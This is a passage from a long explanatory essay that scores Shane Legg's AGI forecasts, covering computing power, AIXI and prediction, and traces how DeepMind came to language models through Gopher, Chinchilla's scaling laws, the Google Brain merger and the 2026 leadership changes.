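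Even if he had that comparison from the start, it dates only the beginning of a process and gives no reason to expect AGI five years after the threshold rather than thirty. The argument from incentives has the same weakness, because a large reward makes people search harder for an algorithm but does not make it easier to find. Legg's date was close to the one in the Kurzweil book that had persuaded him. Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test by convincing human judges in typed conversation that it was a person.

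### Scoring the supercomputer forecast

In the 2009 post, Legg based his case about computing power on a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years. He measured their speed with LINPACK, a benchmark in which a machine solves a very large system of linear equations. The results are given in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where an operation is a basic calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He extrapolated the curve to about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed a little after 2020. The second figure, which he called "just plain nuts", is about the number of grains of sand on all the world's beaches.

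In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) compared these numbers with an estimate of the brain's speed. He assumed that the human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that neurons fire up to about 100 times a second. Multiplying the two gives 10^16 operations a second. The fastest computer of 2008 performed 10^15. If the estimate turned out to be 100 times too low, he wrote, people would have to wait ten years for a big enough machine. On his extrapolation, the leading computer of 2020 would exceed the basic estimate a hundredfold and that of 2030 ten-thousandfold. In 2009 he therefore concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More power would still help, because it would speed up the search for algorithms and make inefficient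 ones usable.

A reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so something must be wrong with the hardware. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its frequency. Engineers who cut the frequency by a factor of ten can run a hundred times as many cores on the same energy and get ten times as much work done, provided the problem divides into many small parts. Neurons fire slowly and in enormous numbers, and Legg pointed out that graphics chips were moving in the same direction.

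His figure for 2020 was nearly right. The official ranking, TOP500's *November 2020* (2020), put the Japanese machine Fugaku first with 442 petaflops, or 4.4 × 10^17 FLOPS. That is a little under half of what he forecast, but he assumed speeds would double roughly every fourteen months, so he was off by less than a year and a half of growth.

On the same measure, the leading machine is on course to fall far short of the figure for 2030. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the leader in November 2026 was a Chinese machine with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOPS. That is five times what Fugaku scored six years earlier, or growth of about 31% a year. At this pace, the leading machine would reach 10^20 FLOPS in about 2041. To reach it before 2030, it would have to become 45 times faster in three years. Growth was already slowing in 2020, when the ranking's organisers referred to a "flattening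 performance growth curve", according to insideHPC's *At SC20* (2020).

Machines built for AI give the opposite result. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) rates Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at 2 × 10^20 FLOPS in March 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, puts its capacity at half that in September 2024, so Colossus reached Legg's 10^20 more than five years before his deadline.

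| Legg's forecast | LINPACK score of the leading machine | Low-precision speed, as used for AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 10^18 by 2020 | 4.4 × 10^17 (November 2020) | 2 × 10^18 (November 2020) |
| 10^20 before 2030 | 2.2 × 10^18 (November 2026) | 2 × 10^20 (March 2025) |

The two columns measure different things. LINPACK measures the speed a machine achieves with 64-bit numbers, while the figure for Colossus is the chips' advertised maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, which carry far fewer digits. Fugaku scored about four and a half times higher on a benchmark that allows lower precision than it did on LINPACK, and the gap is wider on chips designed for AI. Low-precision speed is a fair measure of the power available for training neural networks, because they tolerate imprecise numbers, but Legg didn't plot it.

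The right-hand column matters more for a forecast of AGI, and Legg's feedback loop explains it better than his graph does. Growth in speed on the official ranking slowed. Meanwhile, companies had found algorithms that improved with more computation, which gave them a reason to build much larger machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the computing performance of leading AI systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, and the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that within two years the largest training run could use computing power equal to 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the conversion in *Largest AI Data Center*, that is about 5 × 10^21 operations a second at 8-bit precision, or fifty times the number Legg called "nuts".

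A thirty-day training run at 10^20 operations per second would perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations. A brain working at the thesis's 10^16 would need about 820 years to do as many. Legg was right that computers would far exceed his estimate of the brain, but less right that computing power had stopped being the issue, since developers have since used ten thousand times that estimate and still want more.

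Legg also misjudged where the hardware would come from. In *The Teenies* he forecast that the market for graphics cards would collapse during the decade, because the cards would become more powerful than consumers needed for video games. He softened the forecast within about two weeks. Yet he already knew the cards could help AI, since in the 2009 post he had cited a paper in which they sped up the training of one kind of neural network about a hundredfold. Chips descended from those cards now do most of the world's AI training.

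### The Halloween Scenario

In June 2008 Legg did not yet favour copying the brain over the two other routes discussed in his thesis, simplifying an ideal mathematical theory and evolving programs by artificial selection. The thesis warns that the chances of any of the three are difficult to estimate. The brain appealed to him because the neocortex has much the same six layers everywhere, whether it is handling vision, language or planning. When researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the area for hearing, that area learned to process them. Legg inferred that a single learning method might underlie most of what the cortex does, in which case engineers would need to find only one.

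By autumn 2009, this was his main expectation. He ended a talk in London on 31 October with a slide headed "the Halloween Scenario". Wood (2009) recorded the slide's three assumptions about the early 2020s in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. The second refers to deep belief networks, which are layered neural networks that learn to generate data resembling their training examples.

| Assumption | What happened | Score |
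|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers with a petaflop (10^15 FLOPS) are widely available | Only expensive desktops came close, and only at low precision | Mostly wrong |
| Researchers have powerful algorithms that "explain and replicate deep belief networks" | Much more powerful networks of other kinds, and no full explanation of any of them | Right in substance |
| Scientists understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well | The outline held, but basic features were still emerging | Half right |

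The desktop forecast required a hundredfold improvement, to a petaflop, since Legg put a 2009 PC with two high-end graphics cards at about 10^13 FLOPS. Nvidia's best consumer card of 2022 performs about 83 trillion operations a second in the 32-bit arithmetic he was using, so two of them reach about a sixth of a petaflop. The pair exceeds a petaflop in 8-bit arithmetic, but few people own such a machine. Wood considered this the least contentious of the three assumptions, but it proved the least accurate.

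Legg based the assumption about reward on the views of specialists he had asked, most of whom expected to understand the brain's reward system well before 2020. He reported at the end of 2009 that the evidence pointed to several versions of temporal-difference learning, and he expected this to be resolved within a year or so. But the finding that dopamine cells represent a range of rewards came only in January 2020. The specialists had the right general theory but were too confident about how soon they would work out its details.

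Legg's most important assumption was about neural networks, and it held up well. He expected generative models to fill in for the cortex by the end of 2019. By then, language models were starting to do part of that job, though they did not handle video, touch or movement, as the cortex does.

Legg concluded from his assumptions that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs, and that those with promising results would get time on exaflop supercomputers, a thousand times faster than their desktops. His nightmare was that an almost human-level program might suddenly become far more capable when moved to one of these machines, at a time when nobody had a practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is reliably safe for people however intelligent it becomes. He was right that the theory would be missing. In 2023 he told TIME that the problem was still unsolved, and gave a 70%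 chance of a solution by 2028.

The jump did not happen. In the scenario, researchers discover the algorithm on small computers and only then move it to large ones. Language models became capable because their developers trained them on the largest machines they could get, so ability grew along with the hardware. Those developers were not working on brain-like designs either. Still, the scenario shows that the brain argument gave Legg a plausible way for the ingredients to be ready by the early 2020s, and so a reason to keep a date he already had.

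### Prediction, search and reward

Legg's thesis also contains a theory of what a general intelligence is made of. In 2023 he used it to explain why language models bring AGI closer, though he did not cite it in the 2009 post as a reason for his date.

The theory starts with the problem of prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff asked how an ideal reasoner would predict the next symbol in any sequence. His answer, now known as Solomonoff induction, was to consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express, to favour the short programs, and to shift belief towards the hypotheses that fit the data. The reasoner gives a sequence x this probability:

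ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. ν(x) is the probability that the hypothesis ν assigns to the sequence x, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν, so each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight. To find the probability that a 1 comes next, the reasoner takes ξ for the sequence with a 1 appended and divides it by ξ for the sequence so far.

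Suppose there were only two hypotheses, a fair coin with a 6-bit program and "always 1" with a 10-bit program. The coin starts with 16 times the weight of "always 1". Each 1 that appears halves that ratio, so the two weights are equal after four 1s in a row. After ten, "always 1" has 64 times the coin's weight, and the reasoner gives another 1 a 99% chance. Solomonoff proved that his full version soon predicts about as well as possible whenever a computable process generates the sequence. No computer can run it, because no program can compute K for every hypothesis.

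In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter, who later supervised Legg's doctorate, extended this from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action a at each step and then receives a perception x, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It chooses its action at time t as follows:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(xₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] ξ(xₜ…xₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ)

The formula is easier to read from right to left. ξ gives the probability of each possible future, given the history so far, h, and a series of actions, with the same weighting toward short programs. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards in that future, each discounted by its γ. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do next. Each max assumes the agent will make its best choice at that step, and arg max picks the action that begins the best course. The last step considered, m, goes to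 infinity.

Legg illustrates the setting with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player keeps both after correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so guessing 1 earns an average of 50 cents a round, and guessing 0 or 2 earns 25. AIXI starts with no information about whether the coins are fair. If they keep landing with two heads, hypotheses on which they favour heads gain weight in ξ. Once the agent estimates each coin's chance of heads at above two-thirds, it switches to guessing 2 because that pays more on average.

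Legg described AIXI to Patel as a sequence predictor with search and a reward signal added. He said that with an extremely good predictor, getting to a powerful general agent is "just sort of another step", because the predictor has already solved much of the problem. He thought the large models of 2023 were such predictors, which compressed the world's data, and that developers would be able to extend them into agents.

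### How much of this was hindsight?

Patel had prompted that answer by pointing out that Legg's thesis discusses text compression as a test of intelligence, and that language models learn in much the same way. Legg credits the test to Matt Mahoney, who proposed it in 1999 as a replacement for the Turing test. The test works because a good predictor can give short codes to the text it expects. A symbol with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a letter with a predicted probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English. People predict text well enough to need only about 1, because they also use their knowledge of the world and the logic of what they are reading. Pretraining a language model reduces the same quantity, −log₂ p, averaged over the training text.

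In his thesis, Legg showed mathematically that no simple program can predict every computable sequence, or even every fairly simple one. He therefore suggested that a breakthrough might come when somebody found an elegant and powerful algorithm that efficiently predicted many kinds of sequence. That is a reasonable description of what the design behind today's language models does. He wrote it nine years before that design appeared, so he had linked prediction to general intelligence long before 2023.

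But in 2008 he gave the compression test much less weight. It gets about a page in a long survey of intelligence tests. At the end of that page, he objected that it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general artificial intelligence, and that a young child's knowledge of how to deal with the world would be little help in compressing an encyclopaedia. Hutter was also cautious. In the course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, he roughly equated data compression with intelligence, but listed it among several approaches that were "separately too limited for AGI".

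In his thesis, Legg also emphasized the step from prediction to action more than he did when he talked to Patel. He wrote that even an agent that knew its chess opponent's strategy in detail might need considerable effort to find a way to beat it. AIXI avoids this difficulty only by examining every possible future. With ten possible actions and ten possible perceptions at each step, looking twenty steps ahead means examining 10^40 futures, and a machine that checked 10^20 of them a second would need more than 200 times the age of the universe. Practical versions were much more limited. Wood reports that by October 2009 one called MC-AIXI could learn noughts and crosses, small mazes and simple computer games such as Pac-Man.

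In a January 2010 comment under *The Teenies*, Legg wrote that near-perfect machine translation would require a computer to understand the nature of the world, so people might not truly solve the problem until they had something quite close to AGI. The compression test rests on the same insight, that mastering text takes knowledge of what the text is about. Legg took this as a reason to expect fluent machines late, and did not suggest that training on text might be a way to get that knowledge.

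A more general problem with giving the theory credit is that AIXI contains prediction, search and reward, so almost any successful approach would have fitted it. If agents like DQN had led straight to AGI, Legg could just as fairly have pointed to AIXI's reward signal and choice of actions. The theory gave him a good explanation of why language models worked once they did, and it probably helped him recognise their importance, but it did not lead him to forecast them and it contains no dates.

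### Was the 90% range justified?

Shulman objected that so narrow a range needed defending when well-informed people disagreed. He was questioning Legg's confidence, not his central date. Suppose, for example, that Legg would assign 90% to the years from 2018 to 2036 on his own reasoning and 30% on his peers', and has no particular grounds for trusting his own more. Averaging the two gives 60%. To stay near 90%, he would need a good reason to discount nearly everything the others thought.

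Disagreement about the dates was common. In a survey of 26 contributors to a US-funded study of converging technologies, the median forecast for AI functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085.

Legg defended his forecast by saying that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields agreed with him, though he suspected that this sample was biased. The bias is worse than he allowed, because he counted only people who were interested in, among other things, the exponential growth of computing power. Someone who takes that growth seriously as a route to AGI already accepts one of the forecast's main premises, so agreement within this group is weak evidence that the premise is sound.

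Legg was also quick to dismiss other fields. When he set aside Tenenbaum's view because it came from cognitive science, Shulman asked how much he had been exposed to the subject. Legg said not a lot, but that the papers people had sent him seemed "shaky and speculative", more like philosophy than science. Another commenter had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI in them, and no indication of when things would become clearer. Legg replied with his argument about hints, but on timing he could offer only the specialists' expectations about the reward system.

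The best argument for a wider range was in his own thesis. In June 2008 he wrote that it was impossible to predict when a breakthrough might occur in sequence prediction or other theoretical approaches, and that true breakthroughs are by nature rare and highly unpredictable. Eighteen months later he concluded that computers would soon be fast enough and that the main question was now finding the right algorithms, although by his own earlier account nobody could predict when that would happen.

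## Why did DeepMind underrate language models, and what changed its course?

The breakthrough that Legg could not date came from programs that predict text. DeepMind's founders had rejected the idea behind these programs in their original business plan, where they listed "that language is intelligence expressed" among "mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses", although Legg had discussed text prediction as a test of intelligence in his thesis. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby quotes the plan in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 biography of Hassabis, in a chapter excerpted by UX Magazine.

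Hassabis gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of interviews, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on *The Infinity Machine* (2026). They often met in the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so Hassabis was explaining an outcome he already knew. The business plan and DeepMind's papers from the 2010s are better evidence of what he believed beforehand, and they support his account on the main point.

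### The grounding problem

Hassabis's main objection to language was that words are only symbols. He gave Mallaby the example of a 1990s AI system with a large database that might include the fact that a dog has legs. Given an image of a real dog, the system could not determine from the database which pixels were the legs. Adding more entries would not help, because they would only connect words to other words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

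Hassabis did not think attaching words to pictures would solve the problem either. Mallaby told UX Magazine that Hassabis regarded a picture of a cat as one more symbol, so a system that matched it to the word "cat" still had no connection to anything real. Hassabis was drawing on a neuroscience theory that creatures must act in the world to perceive it properly. He used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass would smash, and not what it feels like to pick one up.

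He concluded that an intelligent machine would need experience, either in a robot's body or in a simulated world. *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (2016), by other researchers, also argued that programs learning language needed a world that was "not only linguistic", though it could be virtual.

### Learning words by acting

DeepMind tested the idea by putting a program inside a simulated building, which it saw as a player would in a first-person video game. *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (Hermann, Hill and colleagues, 2017), which Hassabis co-authored, describes how the program had to work out what words meant by following written instructions.

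In the first experiment, the program was in a room with two objects and received a single word describing one of them. The 59 words covered shapes, colours, patterns, and comparisons such as "larger" and "darker". The program gained a point for moving to the correct object and lost a point for choosing the wrong one. If it had chosen neither after 300 steps, a new round began. The researchers trained 16 copies of each version of the program with different settings and plotted the best five.

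With rewards alone, the program learned nothing, even after millions of rounds. The researchers then gave it extra things to learn while it explored:

- It predicted the next image from the current image and its own action.
- It predicted the words of the instruction from what it could see.
- It predicted rewards, and practised estimating future rewards on stored experience.

The version with all of these learned fastest. In a second experiment, a program that already knew the names of twenty objects learned twenty new names much faster than one starting from nothing.

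Hermann and colleagues took this as promising evidence that machines could learn grounded language. The experiment also showed how little a machine learns from reward when rewards are rare. Each round produced at most one reward but up to 300 images, and the program could use each image to correct a prediction. Language models have the same advantage, because they can learn from every word of their training text. The experiment does not show that text is enough, since the predictions all concerned a world the program could see and move through. But it suggested, a year before OpenAI's first GPT model, that machines might have to learn mostly from prediction.

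A more ambitious simulation failed for the same reason. According to Mallaby, in about 2017 DeepMind built Gaia, a simulated natural landscape, because researchers suspected that the flat floors and right angles of its other simulations were too regular. Programs were supposed to learn tasks such as picking apples, but there were so many possible actions that a program could make ten million attempts without picking one. Mallaby blames the computers of the time and thinks the approach may work now.

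DeepMind kept pursuing the approach after the rise of language models. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) described SIMA, a program that follows free-form instructions in research simulations and commercial video games, using only the screen image, a keyboard and a mouse. The paper described grounding language in perception and action as a requirement for general AI that can follow instructions in any 3D world.

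### Hassabis's first misjudgement: grounding

Hassabis told Mallaby that the grounding problem was "the first thing I misjudged", because language is "more inherently grounded than we thought". He explained that the people companies hire to rate a model's answers have experienced the world directly, so the models "learn from us how to be grounded".

The dates do not fit this explanation well. According to Mallaby, Hassabis dismissed OpenAI's first two GPT models, from 2018 and 2019, as a dead end on the way to AGI, and changed his mind when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. OpenAI had trained the original GPT-3 only to predict text, and did not publish InstructGPT, a version trained on human ratings, until early 2022. Whatever impressed Hassabis in 2020 must therefore have come from training on text.

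The amounts of training data also suggest that the models' knowledge comes mainly from text. InstructGPT's feedback came from about 40 contractors and covered tens of thousands of prompts, while GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, or word fragments. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the model averaged 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% afterwards. Raters can mark down a physically absurd answer, but their feedback seems to add little to what the model knows.

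Besides the explanation about feedback, Mallaby offers a better one. People who live in the physical world wrote the text on the internet, so it already describes that world. A story in which someone drops a glass is more likely to continue with broken pieces than one in which someone drops a cushion. A network that has to predict both stories will do better if it learns which things are fragile, even though it has never held a glass or a cushion.

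Researchers have since looked for this kind of knowledge directly. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of MIT gave place names to Llama 2 models, which were trained only on text, and recorded the networks' internal activity. They could estimate each place's latitude and longitude from that activity with a simple linear formula. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models how similar colours, musical notes and other sensations were, describing them in words or numbers. In 2024 they reported that the answers matched people's judgements well enough to reproduce the colour wheel.

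Language models' knowledge of what things feel like is weaker. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared ratings from people and language models for about 4,400 words. The models agreed closely with people on qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. They agreed less on what people see, smell or taste, and least on which parts of the body people use, such as the hands for a glass. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities. This is roughly what one would expect from Hassabis's example of the glass, although the models date from 2023 or shortly afterwards.

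So Hassabis was wrong about the smashing glass and closer to right about its weight. Legg's definition of AGI concerns cognitive tasks, and a machine can do many of those without knowing how a glass feels in the hand, but that knowledge matters more for a robot that has to pick one up. Hassabis still considers the gap important. In a CNBC interview summarised by stellar-moments.pages.dev, he said that today's language models do not understand the physical world and that the next frontier is "world models", systems that learn how it behaves. It is also becoming harder to test what the leading models can learn from text alone, because developers now train them on images as well.

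### His second misjudgement: the variety of human life

Hassabis had also thought that human behaviour was too varied for any collection of text to cover. He told Mallaby that he would once have put the possibilities at perhaps 10^50 bits of information. He now thinks the number is around ten trillion (10^13), because the internet contains about fourteen trillion words and "that seems to be enough" to capture most of what people do. He was surprised to find less variety than he had supposed.

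This does not follow from the success of language models. The amount of text a model needs does not measure how many different things it can then handle. A language with only 10,000 words has 10^40 possible ten-word strings. Even if only one in every 10^24 made sense, there would be 10^16 sensible ones, about 700 times as many as fourteen trillion words of text could contain. A model trained on all that text would still have to handle sentences that nobody had written before, and language models do this all the time.

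More likely, life is as varied as Hassabis first thought but follows patterns that a network can learn from a small sample. GPT-3's training supports this, since its 300 billion tokens were only about 2% of the number he gives for the internet. DeepMind had seen the same thing with Go, which has about 10^170 legal positions. By 2017 the company's programs could play it better than any human after practising on millions of games, which covered a tiny fraction of those positions. Hassabis therefore had good reason to know that a program can learn to handle a huge range of possibilities from a small sample, but he does not seem to have expected this to apply to ordinary life as well as a board game.

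### From GPT-3 to Gopher

DeepMind responded to GPT-3 quickly. OpenAI published it in May 2020, and the text collection DeepMind built for its own large model dates from that November. DeepMind announced its own model, Gopher, in December 2021. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Gopher, opened by calling natural language communication "core to intelligence". Hassabis was a co-author, but this was less of a reversal of the business plan than it seems. The paper's reason was that language lets people and machines share ideas, and those ideas could still come from somewhere else. Rae and colleagues also described language models as an "ingredient" of intelligence, and cited work by Legg and Hutter on the link between prediction and intelligence.

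The team trained six models, from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and tested them on 152 tasks. Gopher beat the best existing language models on about 81% of the tasks where a comparison was possible. Larger models were much better at reading comprehension and fact-checking, but Google DeepMind (2021) reported that size did not significantly improve results on logical reasoning and common-sense tasks. That was a fair reason to doubt that scaling would be enough, although developers later made large gains in reasoning by adding reinforcement learning.

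"We don't think that language or scale is the only way to go," Oriol Vinyals, who worked on DeepMind's language model Gopher, told Fortune at its launch. He described language models as part of a broader portfolio. Koray Kavukcuoglu, then vice president of research, said that making a product from Gopher was "not the focus right now". Fortune reported that DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft or its own sister company Google.

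The Gopher experiment had a flaw that was hard to see at the time. All six models trained on 300 billion tokens, so comparing them could show the effect of making a model larger, but not the effect of training it on more text. DeepMind's collection contained about 2.35 trillion tokens, of which Gopher used about an eighth.

### Chinchilla and the price of a bigger model

The choice to prioritise model size followed OpenAI's advice. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers reported scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's errors shrink as developers add parameters, data and computation. They recommended using extra computation mostly to train larger models, and stopping training early. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook-style survey, traces the mistake in this advice to measurements from early in training, which favoured large models trained for fewer steps.

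DeepMind tested the advice by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted the results with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, so lower is better. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited text.

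| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's size | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's loss penalty for limited text was nearly five times its penalty for limited size. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so adding 1% more text takes as much computation as adding 1% more parameters. For Gopher, the loss formula implies that the extra text would have reduced the loss about four times as much as the extra parameters.

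DeepMind built Chinchilla to check this. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, for about the same amount of computation. Its predicted loss was only 0.057 lower than Gopher's, which raises the typical probability given to the correct token from 13.6% to 14.4%. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school and university subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. It also beat a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters. The extra text apparently did not improve its grasp of how to handle objects, since it scored 81.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the same as Gopher and well below people's 95%.

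The constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from one of the paper's graphs and refitted the formula. Their constants cut Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher to about 0.026. With DeepMind's constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would do slightly worse than Chinchilla, but with Epoch's it would do better. Both fits correctly predict that Chinchilla outperforms Gopher.

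Developers took from this work a rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may train a smaller model on far more text because it will be cheaper to run.

Less than two years after GPT-3, DeepMind had found a serious mistake in OpenAI's method. It had become interested in language models and skilled at building them.

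### The merger, Gemini and the 2026 reorganisation

In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had built on Chinchilla and trained with human ratings. The company kept it as a research project. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, Pichai demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model.

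In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California, and put Hassabis in charge. In 2017 Brain's researchers had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The two groups had not got on. A former DeepMind researcher recalled colleagues getting into trouble for writing a paper with Brain, according to a summary of Mallaby's book by tianpan.co (2026).

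The merger also ended a waste of computing power. In an interview transcribed by versolexis.pages.dev, Hassabis said that Google had been building two or three versions of its models across the company, and that pooling resources let it build the biggest ones. Pooling mattered more for language models than it would have for DeepMind's earlier projects because, according to the scaling laws, a language model performs better the more computation goes into training it.

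Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023. Mallaby told UX Magazine that by late 2025 Gemini 3 was ahead of ChatGPT on the leaderboards, two and a half years after a merger he thought a business school professor would have expected to fail. Google did not keep that lead. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its planned June launch and Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had left Google for OpenAI.

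In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced a reorganisation on 5 August 2026. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting to Pichai without the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu, who had said in 2021 that a language product was not the focus, now runs one with more than 950 million monthly users, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026).

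Nolan describes the change as formalising Hassabis's move away from daily management and towards AGI strategy and science, and Hassabis told staff that AGI was close. But *Book Review*, a blog post published the following week about Mallaby's biography, calls the change a fall. It says Hassabis had little interest in language models and kept his staff working on weather prediction, theorem-proving and alternative ways of generating text while rivals concentrated on one thing. The post says it was reasonable to look for the next big method, but criticises him for failing to persuade the rest of DeepMind and Google of his vision of superintelligence.

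### A mistaken theory or different priorities?

In Hassabis's explanation to Mallaby, the delay was an intellectual error. A former DeepMind employee instead blames the company's culture in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a blog post written after ChatGPT came out. The former employee takes for granted that DeepMind had the ability and resources to build a model like GPT-3, but says it lacked a reason to, because its researchers wanted to publish in leading journals and work on problems they could declare solved, such as Go and protein folding.

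GPT-3 did not solve anything in that sense. Nobody knew how long OpenAI would have to train it before the result counted as a success, and academic reviewers often reject large systems as "just engineering". It was also an expensive gamble, because in 2019 it was far from clear that getting better at predicting internet text would produce the abilities that followed.

Google Brain's record suggests that a laboratory could fail to build a model like GPT-3 first without sharing Hassabis's theory. Google Brain had Google's computers and worked on language, and there is no sign that worries about grounding held it back. Yet Google's T5 model of 2019 had only 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3.

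Still, the theory is in the business plan, and DeepMind spent years on experiments designed around it. It would also have shaped the company's priorities. The culture described in the blog post made it unattractive to risk a fortune on training with text alone, and anyone who believed that text cannot teach a machine about the world would have expected the gamble to fail.

By Mallaby's account, Hassabis gave up his objection in 2020, so it cannot explain why DeepMind released no chatbot in the following two years. DeepMind's priorities explain that much better. The tianpan.co summary blames his conviction for the loss of the whole period from 2018 to 2022, which is probably about two years too many. It also quotes Hassabis conceding that engineering and scaling were things "we could've done harder and earlier", which concerns effort rather than grounding.

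Some of his colleagues held the older view for longer. In 2021 David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and three co-authors argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the attributes of intelligence, including language. DeepMind was training Gopher-sized language models by then, so the company was following both approaches, much as Vinyals's remark about a portfolio suggests.

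The other two founders had less to do with the change. Legg believed that good prediction brings a machine most of the way to intelligence, so language models were easy for him to accept, but he did not propose building them in his early forecasts. Suleyman had always been the founder keenest to turn AI into products people used, though his main product at DeepMind was an app that warned hospital staff about kidney failure. He left before GPT-3 appeared, so DeepMind had lost the founder most likely to sell a language model by the time it had one worth selling. He turned to language after moving to Google, where he worked on LaMDA, a conversational model. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan, one of Gopher's authors, and the company released a chatbot called Pi the following year.

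## Was planning a missing piece, and how was it supplied?

Legg and Hassabis came to accept that language models would be a large part of AGI, but both said the models still could not plan. DeepMind had spent much of the 2010s building programs that could plan, at least in games. The founders may have identified a real gap, or they may have wanted planning to be necessary because it was what their company did best.

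### What the founders said was missing

In October 2023 Legg told Patel that language models "really are mimicking the data". They could blend things they had seen, such as Harry Potter and a Kanye West rap, but he thought real creativity required searching through possibilities for "hidden gems". He did not expect systems to "truly step beyond their training data until we have powerful search in the process".

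Later in the interview, while discussing how to make AI behave ethically, Legg made a broader criticism. He said that sampling an answer from a model was like "blurting out the first thing", and compared it to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thought. He wanted a system that would list its options, predict what would follow from each and reason step by step. A machine might deliberate in this way without the kind of search that game programs use.

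Hassabis said in January 2025 that models lacked reasoning and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a distant goal into smaller goals and those into actions. In a conversation a year later, published by Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he said that models could make short-term plans but could not yet plan as people do when they spend four years on a degree to have a better job in ten years. He leaned towards thinking that AGI needed one or two more big innovations, and he listed better long-term planning as a candidate. He also thought planners would need world models, because a planner has to predict what its actions will cause. The Chinese technology outlet AI科技大本营 (2026) reported in *“现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”* that he again stressed in June 2026 the need for AI to understand the physical world. He linked this to his 2007 research on the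 hippocampus and described human imagination as a simulator of that world.

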